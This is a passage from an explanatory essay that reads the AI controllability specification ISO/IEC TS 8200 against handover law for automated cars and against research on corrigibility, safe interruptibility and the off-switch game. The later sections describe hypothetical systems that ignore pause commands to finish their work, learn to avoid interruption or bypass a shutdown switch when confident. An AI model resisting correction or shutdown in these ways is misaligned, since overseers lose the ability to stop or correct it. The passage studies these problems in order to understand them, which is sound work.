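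*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt can reproduce the internal activations that steering produces. There are only countably many prompts, while activations lie in a continuous space, so steering almost always moves the model to a state that no prompt can reach. The proof concerns exact internal states, and different states might still lead to the same words. Even so, a claim that a model is controllable is incomplete unless it specifies the means of control, since the refund supervisor can type instructions but may have no access to activations.

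*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found steering less precise than prompting. The researchers asked models for a general quality such as enthusiasm, then for a particular way of expressing it, then for a specific word such as "hooray". Another model graded the answers from 0 to 4. For Gemma-2-9B, the best steering method's score fell from 2.94 on general qualities to 1.72 on specific words, and the other two methods fell below 0.1. Prompting stayed at around 3 throughout.

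The nearest equivalent to Kalman's test comes from *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a framework and software toolkit from researchers at Apple and two universities. *GenCtrl* treats a conversation as a control system whose inputs are the user's messages. A measurement, such as a formality score, turns each answer into a value. The *reachable set* contains all values that some sequence of messages can produce from a given starting point. A model is *controllable* on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every starting point. In practice, the toolkit requires this only for a large share of starting points, such as 90%.

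Nobody can derive these sets from the equations of a large model, so the toolkit estimates them by sampling. If the measurement has *N* possible categories, the number of samples *m* from one starting point must satisfy

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)).

The sample then includes every category with a probability of at least *p*, with confidence 1 − *δ*. Using the formula doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. To check for refund promises with two categories ("promises a refund" and "doesn't"), *p* = 1% and 95% confidence, the refund shop would need 368 sampled conversations from one starting point. If none contained a promise, the shop could be 95% confident that promises occur in fewer than 1% of such conversations. At 100,000 conversations a year, there could still be hundreds of promises.

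Cheng and colleagues found that controllability was fragile even in simple tasks. They asked three small language models for stories with a given level of formality and gave feedback over five turns. None of the models became fully controllable without examples in the prompt. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the requested level even though the feedback included both the target and the score of the last attempt. Image models did worse. The best one was off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20, and none could reliably place an object in a given part of the picture.

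They also measured whether the model delivers the value that the user requested, which they call *calibration*. A model that can produce every level of formality may still give the wrong one when asked. In a test with a single request and no examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random answers would miss by about 0.33. TS 8200 requires a system to "accept and execute" instructions, which is closer to calibration than to controllability in the mathematical sense. The refund supervisor needs the agent to pause when she sends the pause command, not just after some other sequence of messages.

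Larger models were more controllable within the Qwen family, so results from models of at most 14 billion parameters may underestimate the controllability of the much larger ones that companies deploy. Cheng and colleagues also leave the choice of inputs, starting points and measurement to the practitioner, and warn that the guarantees do not transfer to new choices. The refund shop could therefore estimate how often its agent makes promises only after someone had thought to measure them.

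## The 2024 text: how control passes between a system and a human

A system can meet both conditions for controllability while the wrong person, or nobody, is controlling it. Clause 6 of TS 8200 covers how a controller acts on a system and how control passes from one controller to another. Clause 3 defines the main terms in enough detail to analyse a real handover, such as a driver taking back control of an automated car.

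### Control points and spans of control

A *control point* is a part of a system's interface where someone can apply control. It can be a function, a physical facility such as a switch, or a subsystem that receives signals. The delivery robot might have four control points: a stop switch on its lid, a remote-steering function, a setting for its maximum speed and a receiver for new routes.

A *span of control* is the subset of control points that a controller can use for a specific purpose. To stop the robot, an operator could press the switch or set the maximum speed to zero. To send it to another address, she could use the route receiver or steer it there herself. The robot therefore has several spans, and ISO/IEC notes in clause 6.1 that each control can have its own span.

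Clause 6.1 distinguishes facilities that developers built for control, such as the stop switch, from ordinary functions that can also be used for it, such as the speed setting. Relying on ordinary functions saves money, but they may be inadequate in an emergency. For instance, the robot's software might apply a new speed limit only at the next junction.

According to the same clause, control is effective if it meets at least three criteria. The controller has to act when the system is controllable for the purpose with acceptable side effects, use the correct span, and get the intended result. This is stricter than the definition of controllability. An operator who stops a robot on a level crossing has controlled it, but with unacceptable side effects. The clause doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, so a rule based on it would have to specify this.

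### Transfer, engagement and disengagement

A *transfer of control* is a change of controller. It consists of *disengagement*, in which one controller releases a set of control points, and *engagement*, in which another takes them over. For example, when Ana's shift as the robot's remote operator ends and Ben's begins, her console releases the steering function and the route receiver, and his takes them over.

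Nobody has steered, stopped or rerouted the robot during this exchange. ISO/IEC TS 8200 states in a note to the definition that a transfer hands over control points and does not entail applying any control. If the robot was rolling towards a pothole before six, it will keep rolling towards it afterwards unless Ben intervenes.

A log that records the transfer as complete therefore proves only that Ben could act, not that he did or that he knew he needed to. Anyone who drafts a rule on handovers should distinguish between having control, knowing it is needed, and using it. Otherwise, a company could meet the requirement "control must pass to a human within five seconds" by assigning the control points to somebody who is asleep.

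The definitions don't specify which of the two halves comes first. If Ana releases the steering before Ben takes it over, nobody can steer remotely for a moment. If Ben takes over first, both briefly hold the steering and can send contradictory commands. Developers could avoid both problems by making the change an atomic operation, which happens either completely or not at all. That works for software permissions, but Ben needs more time to turn his attention to the steering than the software needs to transfer the permissions.

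Engagement can also include a confirmation "about the transfer of control to a controller". This could mean either that the system tells Ben he now has control or that Ben tells the system he has accepted it. A message on his screen guards against Ben not knowing that he is responsible, but he would have to press a button to show that he is there to take over. A careful developer would probably want both, but the note only states that a confirmation is possible, and the definition of disengagement has no such note.

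Controllers release and take over "a set" of control points, which need not be all of them, so Ben could take the steering while Ana keeps the route receiver. A controller must also be *authorised*, so a thief who hijacks the robot's steering is not a controller, and the hijacking is not a transfer of control. The hijacking might put the robot in an out of control state, since security is among the listed causes, but only if the robot can no longer receive or carry out Ben's instructions.

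### Uncertainty on both sides

According to the introduction of TS 8200, uncertainty during a transfer can exist on the side of the AI system and of the external agent. The December 2023 draft referred only to "both sides", which a reader might have taken to mean the outgoing and incoming controllers. The published wording is clearer, but it puts Ana and Ben together on the external agent's side and so draws no attention to misunderstandings between them.

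The robot may be unable to tell whether Ben is at his desk, and it may not recognise that it needs him. One technique for recognising that need is out-of-distribution detection, which compares the data a system meets in operation with the data it was trained on. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, describes it as a way to monitor assumptions hidden in the training data. A robot trained in dry weather could detect the mismatch on its first snowy day and call the operator. The technique would not help in the garden gate example, where the surroundings are familiar and the fault lies in the scoring.

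A human taking control may not know what the system was doing or why. Researchers call the result an out-of-the-loop performance problem. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs, traces it to problems with monitoring, vigilance and trust; poor feedback from opaque automated systems; and lower engagement as the level of automation rises.

A better display can help with poor feedback, but whether it helps with engagement is less clear, because an operator who rarely has to act has little reason to watch. The operator may therefore become less ready to use the controls as the system improves, which complicates the reasonable claim in clause 5.1 that controllability matters at every level of automation.

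### What a handover costs

TS 8200 defines the *cost of control* as the resources used to control a system, including time, space, energy and material, plus the external effects. These include every effect and side effect of the control, such as a change to the environment.

Suppose the robot company's operators take over 200 times a day. Each time, the operator spends 40 seconds reading the screen and understanding the situation, then 10 seconds steering. The transfers take about 2.2 hours of working time a day and the steering about half an hour, so the company would save more time by improving the screen than by improving the joystick. Robots waiting on the pavement may also force someone in a wheelchair to go round them on the road. The definition counts this as a cost too, although nobody records it as an expense.

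The definition covers only the cost of control, but the contents list has separate clauses for the cost of control (6.9) and the cost of control transfer (6.10). The introduction cites clause 6.9 for the cost of transfer, which looks like a mistake. The December draft has the same reference.

### When the controller is a machine

When a product consists of an AI part and a controlling part, as in clause 5.1, the controller is a machine. The diagram of control in clause 6.1 shows the controller as a stick figure, with a note that the figure does not necessarily represent a human.

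Clause 5.1 allows an external agent to work out how to control the system using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The delivery robot's stop command could therefore come from a second program that learned when to stop robots. That program's developers could get its objective wrong, just as the robot's developers did. If the program loses points for every late parcel, it may learn to stop the robot too rarely.

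Clauses 1 to 5 also don't require the two parts to be independent, despite the word "external". A manufacturer can ship both parts in the same box, and they can share a battery or a radio link. If they share a battery, a flat one would simultaneously disable the robot's brakes and the program that applies them.

The two-part model makes it harder to describe a handover from a machine to a person. Under clause 5.1, an AI system does not control itself, so it can't be the controller that releases its own control points. Yet the clause also adopts the sense used in the 2020 report on trustworthiness, in which an operator takes over control from the AI system.

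Both statements can be true if the system under control is larger than the AI. In an automated car, the system can be the vehicle, and the control points can be its steering and brakes. The automation and the driver are two agents that take turns as controller. Although the automation is built into the car, it can count as an external agent because clause 5.1 treats the built-in controlling part of a product as one.

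### A handover at 130 km/h

UN Regulation 157 shows how such a handover works in law. It sets the conditions for approving cars with an automated lane-keeping system (ALKS), which steers the car and controls its speed within a lane. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). It predates TS 8200 by more than three years, so its drafters did not use the specification's terms.

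In June 2022 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted an amendment that raised the maximum operating speed to 130 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), it also added provisions on lane changes, emergency vehicles and minimal-risk manoeuvres, in which a car brings itself to the safest condition it can reach, usually a stop. The amendment took effect on 4 January 2023, according to the database's page on the original regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

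According to the regulation's introduction, as reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, the active system performs the driving task instead of the driver and has to manage every situation, including failures. The driver can override the system at any time. When the system needs the driver, it issues a *transition demand*, and the car must immediately suspend any built-in display that the driver is using for something else, such as a film. If the driver does not respond appropriately, the car must be able to come to a stop.

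The specification's terms fit these steps as follows.

| Step | In the terms of TS 8200 |
|---|---|
| The driver activates the lane-keeping system | The driver disengages from steering and speed, and the system engages |
| The system issues a transition demand | A signal to the next controller; no control points have changed hands |
| The car suspends the film | A measure against uncertainty on the human side |
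| The driver takes over | The driver engages and the system disengages |
| The driver steers round an obstacle | The driver applies control, after the transfer |
| The driver does not respond and the car stops | No transfer; the system remains the controller and changes the car's state |
| The driver overrides the system without a demand | A transfer that the incoming controller starts |

"Disengagement" has a narrower meaning elsewhere in the car industry. In California, manufacturers that test autonomous vehicles on public roads must report their technology's disengagements each year, so the word refers to the machine giving up control. Under TS 8200, a driver who activates lane keeping also disengages.

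A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second. The table shows how far it travels during handovers of different lengths, with distances at 60 km/h for comparison.

| Time until the driver takes over | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 83 m | 181 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 50 seconds | 833 m | 1,806 m |

If the driver never responds, the car also needs room to stop. Suppose it is travelling at 130 km/h, waits ten seconds, and then brakes at a steady 4 metres per second squared, about half as hard as an emergency stop on a dry road. Braking takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car travels 524 metres from the start of the demand before it stops, and the automation controls it throughout.

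The distance to the car in front is much shorter than that. The regulation sets a minimum following distance, which the EU text in the legal database Lexploria gives as

*d*_min = *v*_ALKS × *t*_front,

where *v*_ALKS is the car's speed in metres per second and *t*_front is a minimum time gap that depends on the speed. With a gap of two seconds, for example, the distance at 130 km/h is 72 metres. If the lane-keeping system stopped controlling the car when it issued the demand, and the car kept its speed, it would cover those 72 metres in two seconds. Should the traffic ahead be standing still, it would hit the last car long before a driver who needed ten seconds had taken over.

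The outgoing controller therefore has to keep driving until the incoming one is ready. The regulation ensures this by having the system handle failures and by providing for a stop if nobody responds. The definitions in TS 8200 would also allow the automation to release the steering first and the driver to take it when he can. A committee basing a requirement on the specification would have to add a rule about the order, for instance that no controller may release a control point needed for safety until another confirms that it holds that point.

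### What the human brings to the handover

The law may allow the driver to be thinking about something else when the demand arrives. British law counts a vehicle as driving itself if it is "not being controlled, and does not need to be monitored, by an individual". According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, cars approved under Regulation 157 for use in the United Kingdom should meet this test, although the agency reviews each case. A person who need not monitor the road has to work out what is happening before making a sensible decision.

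Research on driving treats monitoring as a task that can be transferred on its own. Lu, Cabrall and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and a research centre in Singapore, define a driving state by who performs each of three tasks: steering, controlling speed, and monitoring. A *transition* is the process of changing from one driving state to another. With two parties and three tasks, eight combinations are possible in theory.

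This definition covers a case that TS 8200 leaves out. A car may signal the driver to start watching the road while it continues to steer and brake. Lu and colleagues count this as a transition because monitoring has passed to the driver, but under TS 8200 it is not a transfer of control because no control point has passed to the driver. The extra seconds of watching may determine whether a later takeover succeeds, so a rule on handovers could explicitly require such a stage.

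In simple traffic, drivers can stabilise a car within a few seconds of a handover, but decisions such as whether to overtake benefit from more time. A driving-simulator experiment with 16 participants compared five seconds' notice with fifty. In the first minute of manual driving, participants controlled speed and distance better and were more aware of the traffic around them after the longer notice. Both also improved when participants had not been playing a game on a tablet before the handover, although their steering was worse at first.

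The experiment suggests that a takeover time measured when the driver's hands reach the wheel is too optimistic. In the specification's terms, such a measurement records the engagement, and the quality of the control that follows must be measured separately. With sixteen people in a simulator, the experiment can't establish how long a handover should take for everyone. The handovers were also routine, and an emergency might go worse.

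Human fallback therefore requires the automation to drive safely for as long as the handover takes. A driver can be a good fallback for an exit that the car can predict a kilometre ahead. But if the steering fails in a bend and the car will leave the road in two seconds, the driver cannot serve as a fallback, however good the warning is. A designer who relies on the driver in that case has named them as the controller without giving them enough time to take control.

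### Controllability as the driver's chance of avoiding harm

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, deals with this problem more directly than TS 8200. Engineers who apply it assess each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and its controllability. The controllability class depends on the probability that the driver can intervene successfully.

In ISO 26262, controllability is a property of an event and a driver, whereas in TS 8200 it is a property of the system. The same car can be easy to control when a display fails and almost impossible to control when the steering fails. Under TS 8200, it is controllable in both cases as long as it represents its states and carries out instructions. The ISO 26262 definition therefore covers whether an intervention would help in time, which is what a safety regulator usually cares about.

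*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a way to keep the idea of controllability for cars without a driver. Its measure, *transferability*, is a vehicle's ability to pass control from its main driving system to a dedicated fallback and reach a safe state before a fault can cause a hazard. Standards engineers call the time available for this the *fault-tolerant time interval*. Control passes from one machine to another, which TS 8200 permits.

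Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h and the interval is four seconds. The shuttle needs half a second to detect a fault, another half to start its fallback, and 1.4 seconds to brake to a standstill on a dry road. The total is 2.4 seconds, so the transfer succeeds. On ice, the shuttle can slow down only a quarter as quickly, so braking takes 5.6 seconds. The total rises to 6.6 seconds, and the fallback fails to prevent the hazard even though it works as designed.

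For such cases, the paper compares the transferability that developers claim at design time with what tests support in particular conditions. It uses four classes, from T0 (seamless transfer) to T3 (no achievable fallback). If the shuttle's developers claim T1 but tests on ice support only T3, the gap is two classes, and the claim is invalid for icy roads unless the developers change the design or keep the shuttle off them. If the gap were one class, they would have to qualify the claim, test more, or restrict where the shuttle runs.

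The developers must also report the type of fault, the conditions, the assumed interval and the number of tests, and must base the class on a cautious estimate of the success rate instead of the rate they observed. Engineers at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and elsewhere offer the proposal to standards bodies as a supplement. Its thresholds still need calibrating for each kind of vehicle and situation, so no regulator could adopt it as it stands. Even so, its requirement that a transfer finish before a deadline, in stated conditions, would suit a standard on AI agents as well as one on cars.

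The paper adds a second measure, *predictability*, which is how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate its next move before they have to commit to their own. TS 8200 gives a pedestrian no role in controlling the shuttle because she holds none of its control points, but whether she steps off the kerb can depend on what she expects the shuttle to do.

### Clauses 6.2 to 9

The free sample contains only the titles and page numbers of the remaining clauses.

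| Clauses | Subjects in the contents list | Pages on which they start |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 to 6.4 | Process of control, control points, span of control | 11 to 13 |
| 6.5 to 6.7 | Transfer, engagement and disengagement of control | 13 to 16 |
| 6.8 to 6.10 | Uncertainty during transfer, cost of control, cost of control transfer | 17 to 18 |
| 6.11 | Collaborative control | 18 |
| 7.1 and 7.2 | Considerations; general requirements; requirements on continuous learning systems | 19 to 21 |
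| 7.3 | Controllability levels | 21 |
| 8 | Principles, and the inception, design and development stages | 22 to 25 |
| 9 | Verification and validation | 26 to 28 |
| Annexes A and B | Examples of documentation for verification and validation | 30 and 32 |

The December ISO/IEC draft has the same clause titles, so the structure was settled before the ballot. The Russian standard based on the committee draft does not help a reader without the paid text, because its Gostinfo catalogue entry gives the scope and length (32 pages) but none of the clauses.

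Reaction to uncertainty during transfer is one of the four areas in the specification's scope, yet clause 6.8, which covers it, starts and ends on page 17. Clause 6.10.2, on estimating the cost of a transfer, shares page 18 with four other headings. The page numbers don't show what either clause recommends, but clause 6.10.2 has little room for a detailed method, so companies will probably have to devise their own estimates.

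The requirements in clause 7.2, including those for systems that continue to learn after release, take up less than two pages. Clause 7.3, on levels, starts on page 21 and ends by page 22. A regulator who hopes to cite a level in a law, as engineers cite the classes of ISO 26262, should check in the paid text whether the levels have measurable criteria.

Clause 8 covers design in more detail than any other stage. It has headings for architecture, training data, risk management and considerations for safety-critical systems, all starting on page 25. It has no heading for when a system is in use, although clause 5.1 refers to an "operation and monitoring stage" in which a human can be in the loop of control.

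Clause 9 and the annexes take up about eight pages, roughly a quarter of the document. Verification generally means checking that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. Clause 9 divides controllability testing into functional and non-functional tests. In ordinary engineering usage, a functional test of the lane-keeping system would check that the driver's override works, and a non-functional test might measure how quickly it takes effect.

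Clause 9.2.3 is titled "Retrospective validation". Repeating tests is especially important for AI. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task, changes the model's internal weights and makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. A system that learned continuously would always have this problem. For example, if the lane-keeping software learned from each day's driving, a test in March of how reliably it recognises the need for a transition demand would not establish how reliably it does so in June.

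The same survey found in 2024 that standards for AI safety in cars lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how far a system's behaviour depends on data and in covering its whole life cycle. Car regulators set deadlines and speed limits, which are missing from the opening clauses of TS 8200, while general AI standards cover the effects of software changes more fully. A handover requirement for systems that keep learning would need both a time limit and a duty to retest after each significant change.

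## Whether the 2024 text reaches a system's goals

Clauses 1 to 5 of TS 8200 allow control over a system's goals at several points but never require it. The word "objective" appears once in the free sample, in a definition borrowed from software engineering, and "goal" and "alignment" don't appear. A developer could ignore a system's objectives and still follow every recommendation in those clauses, unless a customer or other stakeholder had written objectives into the requirements.

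### The goals test, clause by clause

| Clause | Opening towards goals | What the clause asks of developers and other stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5, control | The corrective action can be retraining | Nothing; it is a definition |
| 3.12, safe state | A tendency to resist correction could make a state unsafe | Nothing; it is a definition |
| 3.16 and 3.25, control point and function | An objective can serve as a control point | Nothing; they are definitions |
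| 5.1, concept of controllability | A human can decide "control logics" and give the system feedback | They should consider and practise controllability if the system can affect users, the environment or society |
| 5.3.1, target states | The stakeholders' requirements can cover objectives | They should identify the target states and test the transitions to them |
| 5.3.3, process of transition | Training can be a state of the system | Nothing; it describes possibilities |
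| 7.2.2, continuous learning | Objectives can change when a system learns after release | Outside the free sample |
| 8.3.4, training data | Data helps to shape what a system pursues | Outside the free sample |

Two definitions offer the most direct way to read the text as covering a system's goals. A control point can be a function, and a function is a "defined objective or characteristic action" of a system, so a developer could treat an objective as a control point. The delivery robot's makers could expose its scoring rule just as they expose its speed setting, so that an authorised person could change the rule from "parcel has left the compartment" to "parcel is at the door". ISO/IEC probably didn't intend this reading, since the definition of a function comes from a general vocabulary for software engineers.

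Training also fits the specification's account of states. Clause 5.3.3 gives the example of a deep-learning system that finishes training and moves to a state in which it saves the model to disk. If training is a state, a controller can send a system back into it. The robot company could define three states, "trained on the gate score", "retraining" and "trained on the door score", and name the last as the target. An engineer would start the retraining through a control point. Clause 5.3.1 recommends verifying and validating the transition, which would include checking that the robot goes to the door.

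The definition of control supports this reading because it doesn't limit corrective action to stopping or steering. An operator who compares each delivery log with a photograph would notice the parcels at the gate and could correct the system with a new scoring rule. The standard of correctness still comes from outside the system, based on the output the company expects and the states stakeholders accept.

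A trained system, however, has both a written objective, which is the score its developers used to train it, and an acquired objective, which is the aim that best describes its behaviour after training. Suppose every house in the robot's training data had a doormat. The retrained robot may have learned to look for doormats, in which case it would leave the parcel next door when a house has none. An engineer can read the written objective in a file and change it, so it can meet the specification's recommendations for a state. The acquired objective doesn't fit the recommendation that states be observable, because nobody can look it up in a neural network.

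The inherited vocabulary blurs this distinction. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system by its "human-defined objectives" but an AI agent as an automated entity that acts "to achieve its goals". Its list of general AI terms defines neither "objective" nor "goal". A regulator who required that "the controller can change the system's objective" would have to specify whether this meant the written objective or the acquired one.

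Clause 5.1 counts against a broad reading because it distinguishes the specification's use of "control" from that in ISO/IEC 23894, the AI risk-management standard. In ISO/IEC 23894, control is an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk. A company's decision to change how it rewards a model looks more like this second kind of control than like an instruction to a running system. A committee that wanted the specification to cover such decisions should therefore say so explicitly.

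If the rest of the document contains a rule about objectives, it is most likely in the clauses on continuous learning and training data. But those clauses could cover only how to keep the stop function working after an update, and their titles fit either possibility.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

The second condition for controllability is that a system "can accept and execute" instructions, and a system is out of control when it "cannot" do so. Both phrases concern ability. Suppose developers trained the refund agent on the number of claims it closes, and the supervisor presses "pause" while 40 claims are waiting. The agent receives the instruction and its pause function works, but it processes the 40 claims first. On a literal reading, the agent was never out of control, because it could have paused.

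A language model may be able to obey a stop command and still sometimes ignore it, because its response varies with the circumstances. It might pause in 97 tests out of 100 and carry on in the three where it would lose the most points by pausing. An engineer might object that a program can do only what its code leads it to do, so an agent that ignores a command can't execute it, but that reasoning fits a rule-based program, which either has a working stop routine or doesn't. One successful test proves that a system can stop. Showing that it is disposed to stop takes many tests, including some in which it would lose something by stopping. The verb "accept" could cover disposition, but ISO/IEC doesn't define it.

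The listed causes of an out of control state have a similar gap. Interrupted communication counts as a cause whether a tunnel blocked the robot's signal or training had led the robot to choose streets with poor reception. A better antenna would fix the tunnel problem, but a robot that had learned to avoid being stopped might find another street with poor reception.

The definition of a safe state is a partial remedy. A safe state must not lead to loss of control, so a system that tends to evade its switch is arguably in an unsafe state before anyone tries to use the switch. But clause 3 has no definition of "loss of control", and an assessor would still need evidence of the tendency.

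How much a system's disposition matters depends on where the control point is. If the supervisor revokes the refund agent's access at the bank, the bank rejects further payments whatever the agent does. If she types "please pause" into its chat window, whether it pauses depends on how the model responds. Both routes fit the definition of a control point in TS 8200, so anyone who writes a requirement based on it should specify which kind they mean.

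### Corrigibility

Researchers were studying the disposition to accept correction well before the drafting of TS 8200 began. They call it corrigibility, after a 2015 workshop paper of that name by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. A system that pursues almost any objective will achieve less of it if switched off, so avoiding shutdown serves the objective even if the system has no instinct for self-preservation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's summary that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

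*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the shutdown problem as three demands on a system:

- People can safely turn it off by activating a shutdown mechanism.
- It neither blocks the mechanism nor forces its activation.
- It pursues its objectives effectively as long as nobody shuts it down.

The two conditions in TS 8200 cover most of what a working mechanism needs, but Clauses 1 to 5 contain no requirement that the system not interfere with the mechanism.

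Soares and colleagues examined whether developers could meet such demands by adjusting the system's objective. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for finishing its round and 0 if someone stops it, so it gains by blocking the switch. If its developers add 10 points when it is stopped, it gets 10 either way and has no reason to block the switch or to press it. But it also has no reason to look after the switch, so if checking the wiring loses the robot 0.1 points, it does better by skipping the check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly summarise the 2015 result as showing that developers can, at best, make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

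Corrigibility in the 2015 sense also covers more than shutdown. A corrigible system doesn't deceive its operators, it helps maintain safety mechanisms, and any new systems it builds are corrigible too. None of these properties appears in the definition of controllability, which concerns what someone can do to a single system.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a more unusual adjustment, giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. If the system became capable enough to overcome its restraints, it would then presumably use that capability to shut itself down. This drops the requirement that a system not force its own shutdown. Conitzer warns that the system might do enormous damage in order to be turned off, or first create other powerful AI systems to make sure its shutdown succeeded.

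In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent would prefer a good hour's work to a bad hour's work but have no preference between stopping after one hour and stopping after two. Its preferences would be incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks some pairs of options nor regards them as equally good. Unlike the compensated robot's indifference, this lack of preference doesn't depend on an exact balance of points that a small penalty could upset.

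### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked the narrower question of how people can interrupt a system that is still learning without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between two streets. A delivery in Mill Street earns 10 points, and one in Park Street earns 7. Operators force the robot to turn back on half of its trips to Mill Street, and it then earns 2. An algorithm that learns from what actually happens will value Mill Street at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The robot will therefore learn to choose Park Street, where nobody interrupts it.

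A safely interruptible algorithm learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted, so it values Mill Street at 10 and keeps choosing it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, has this property because it values a situation by the best action available there. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the system took, including any that an operator forced on it, so it must be modified to be safely interruptible.

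A robot with this property learns nothing from the operators' interventions. If they turn it back because Mill Street runs along an unfenced canal, it will return the next day. The result also doesn't automatically carry over to language models, which developers mostly train with methods other than Q-learning. A standard for systems that keep learning after release could still adopt the idea, since an assessor can check how a learning algorithm treats interruptions without knowing what the system is for.

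### The off-switch game

In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a stop command is evidence about what people want. A robot considers an action whose value to a human is *U*. It can act at once and bypass the switch, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's aim is to maximise value for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what *U* is. What it gains by waiting is

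Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the expected value and *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, and switching off yields 0. A perfect human would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. If the robot leaves the switch alone and waits for the human to decide, it therefore gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is 3.2 more than it gets by acting at once.

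Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth exactly 2.8. A human who never makes mistakes would always allow it, so waiting yields 2.8, the same as bypassing the switch. If the human wrongly stops the robot 10% of the time, waiting yields 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, which is less than the robot gets by bypassing the switch.

The table adds a robot that is confident but not certain. An error means stopping a good action or allowing a bad one.

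| The robot's belief about the action | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −8 (40%) | 2.8 | 6 | 5.08 | 35% |
| +10 (95%) or −8 (5%) | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.51 | 4% |
| Exactly 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.52 | 0% |

The unsure robot tolerates a human who is wrong a third of the time, but the confident one would bypass a human who is wrong once in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. Therefore, a system that grows more confident, rightly or wrongly, has less reason to accept correction.

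Accepting every stop command isn't always desirable either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. TS 8200 handles this by defining a controller as an authorised person or program. The toddler has no authority to stop the car, so the car doesn't need to judge how rational the child is.

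The game also depends on the robot treating the human's decision as informative. If the decision were random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. In the first example, if the human decided by tossing a coin, the value of waiting would fall to 1.4. TS 8200 only requires an instruction to change the system's state, not its objective, so a robot can follow the specification and stop at every garden gate when told to without learning anything from the instructions.

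### Later work on the game

The original analysis of human error in the off-switch game assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such simplifying assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and error, showing that it depends on only five statistics.

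A more serious problem arises when the human and the AI have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI can always defer to a perfectly rational human who is fully informed, but that a fully informed AI never needs to defer. In between, partial information creates new incentives to disable the switch. Suppose the robot's scanner identifies an object on the path as an empty box, while the operator sees only a dark shape on her camera and would stop the robot in case it is a child. If the robot shares her aims but can't tell her what it knows, it may serve those aims better by ignoring her, so good objectives don't guarantee that a system will accept correction.

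This result makes the specification's first condition, that a system represent its states to a controller, relevant to goal-level control. The more the operator can see, the less often even a well-meaning system would do better by overriding her. This is a good reason for detailed displays, even on systems whose objectives nobody doubts.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier reformulation of the problem was artificial and that its robot doesn't learn the human's preferences, although human behaviour is supposed to be the ultimate source of information about them. It models the problem as a signalling game, in which the human has private information and the robot draws conclusions from what she does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an *assistance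 game*, in which an AI helps a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. "Non-Archimedean" refers to values that no amount of a lesser value can outweigh. For example, no number of on-time deliveries would justify disabling an off switch.

These refinements still assume that the robot in the game already aims at what is good for the human, and this assumption matters most for a standard. A robot trained to empty its compartment has no such aim, so a stop command gives it no reason to change course. The game therefore shows why a well-aligned system would accept correction, but not how to get a misaligned one to do so. Developers would first have to build systems with the right aim. There is some progress on this. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a method that helped users effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, although Minecraft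 is far simpler than a street or an office.

### The case for leaving goals out

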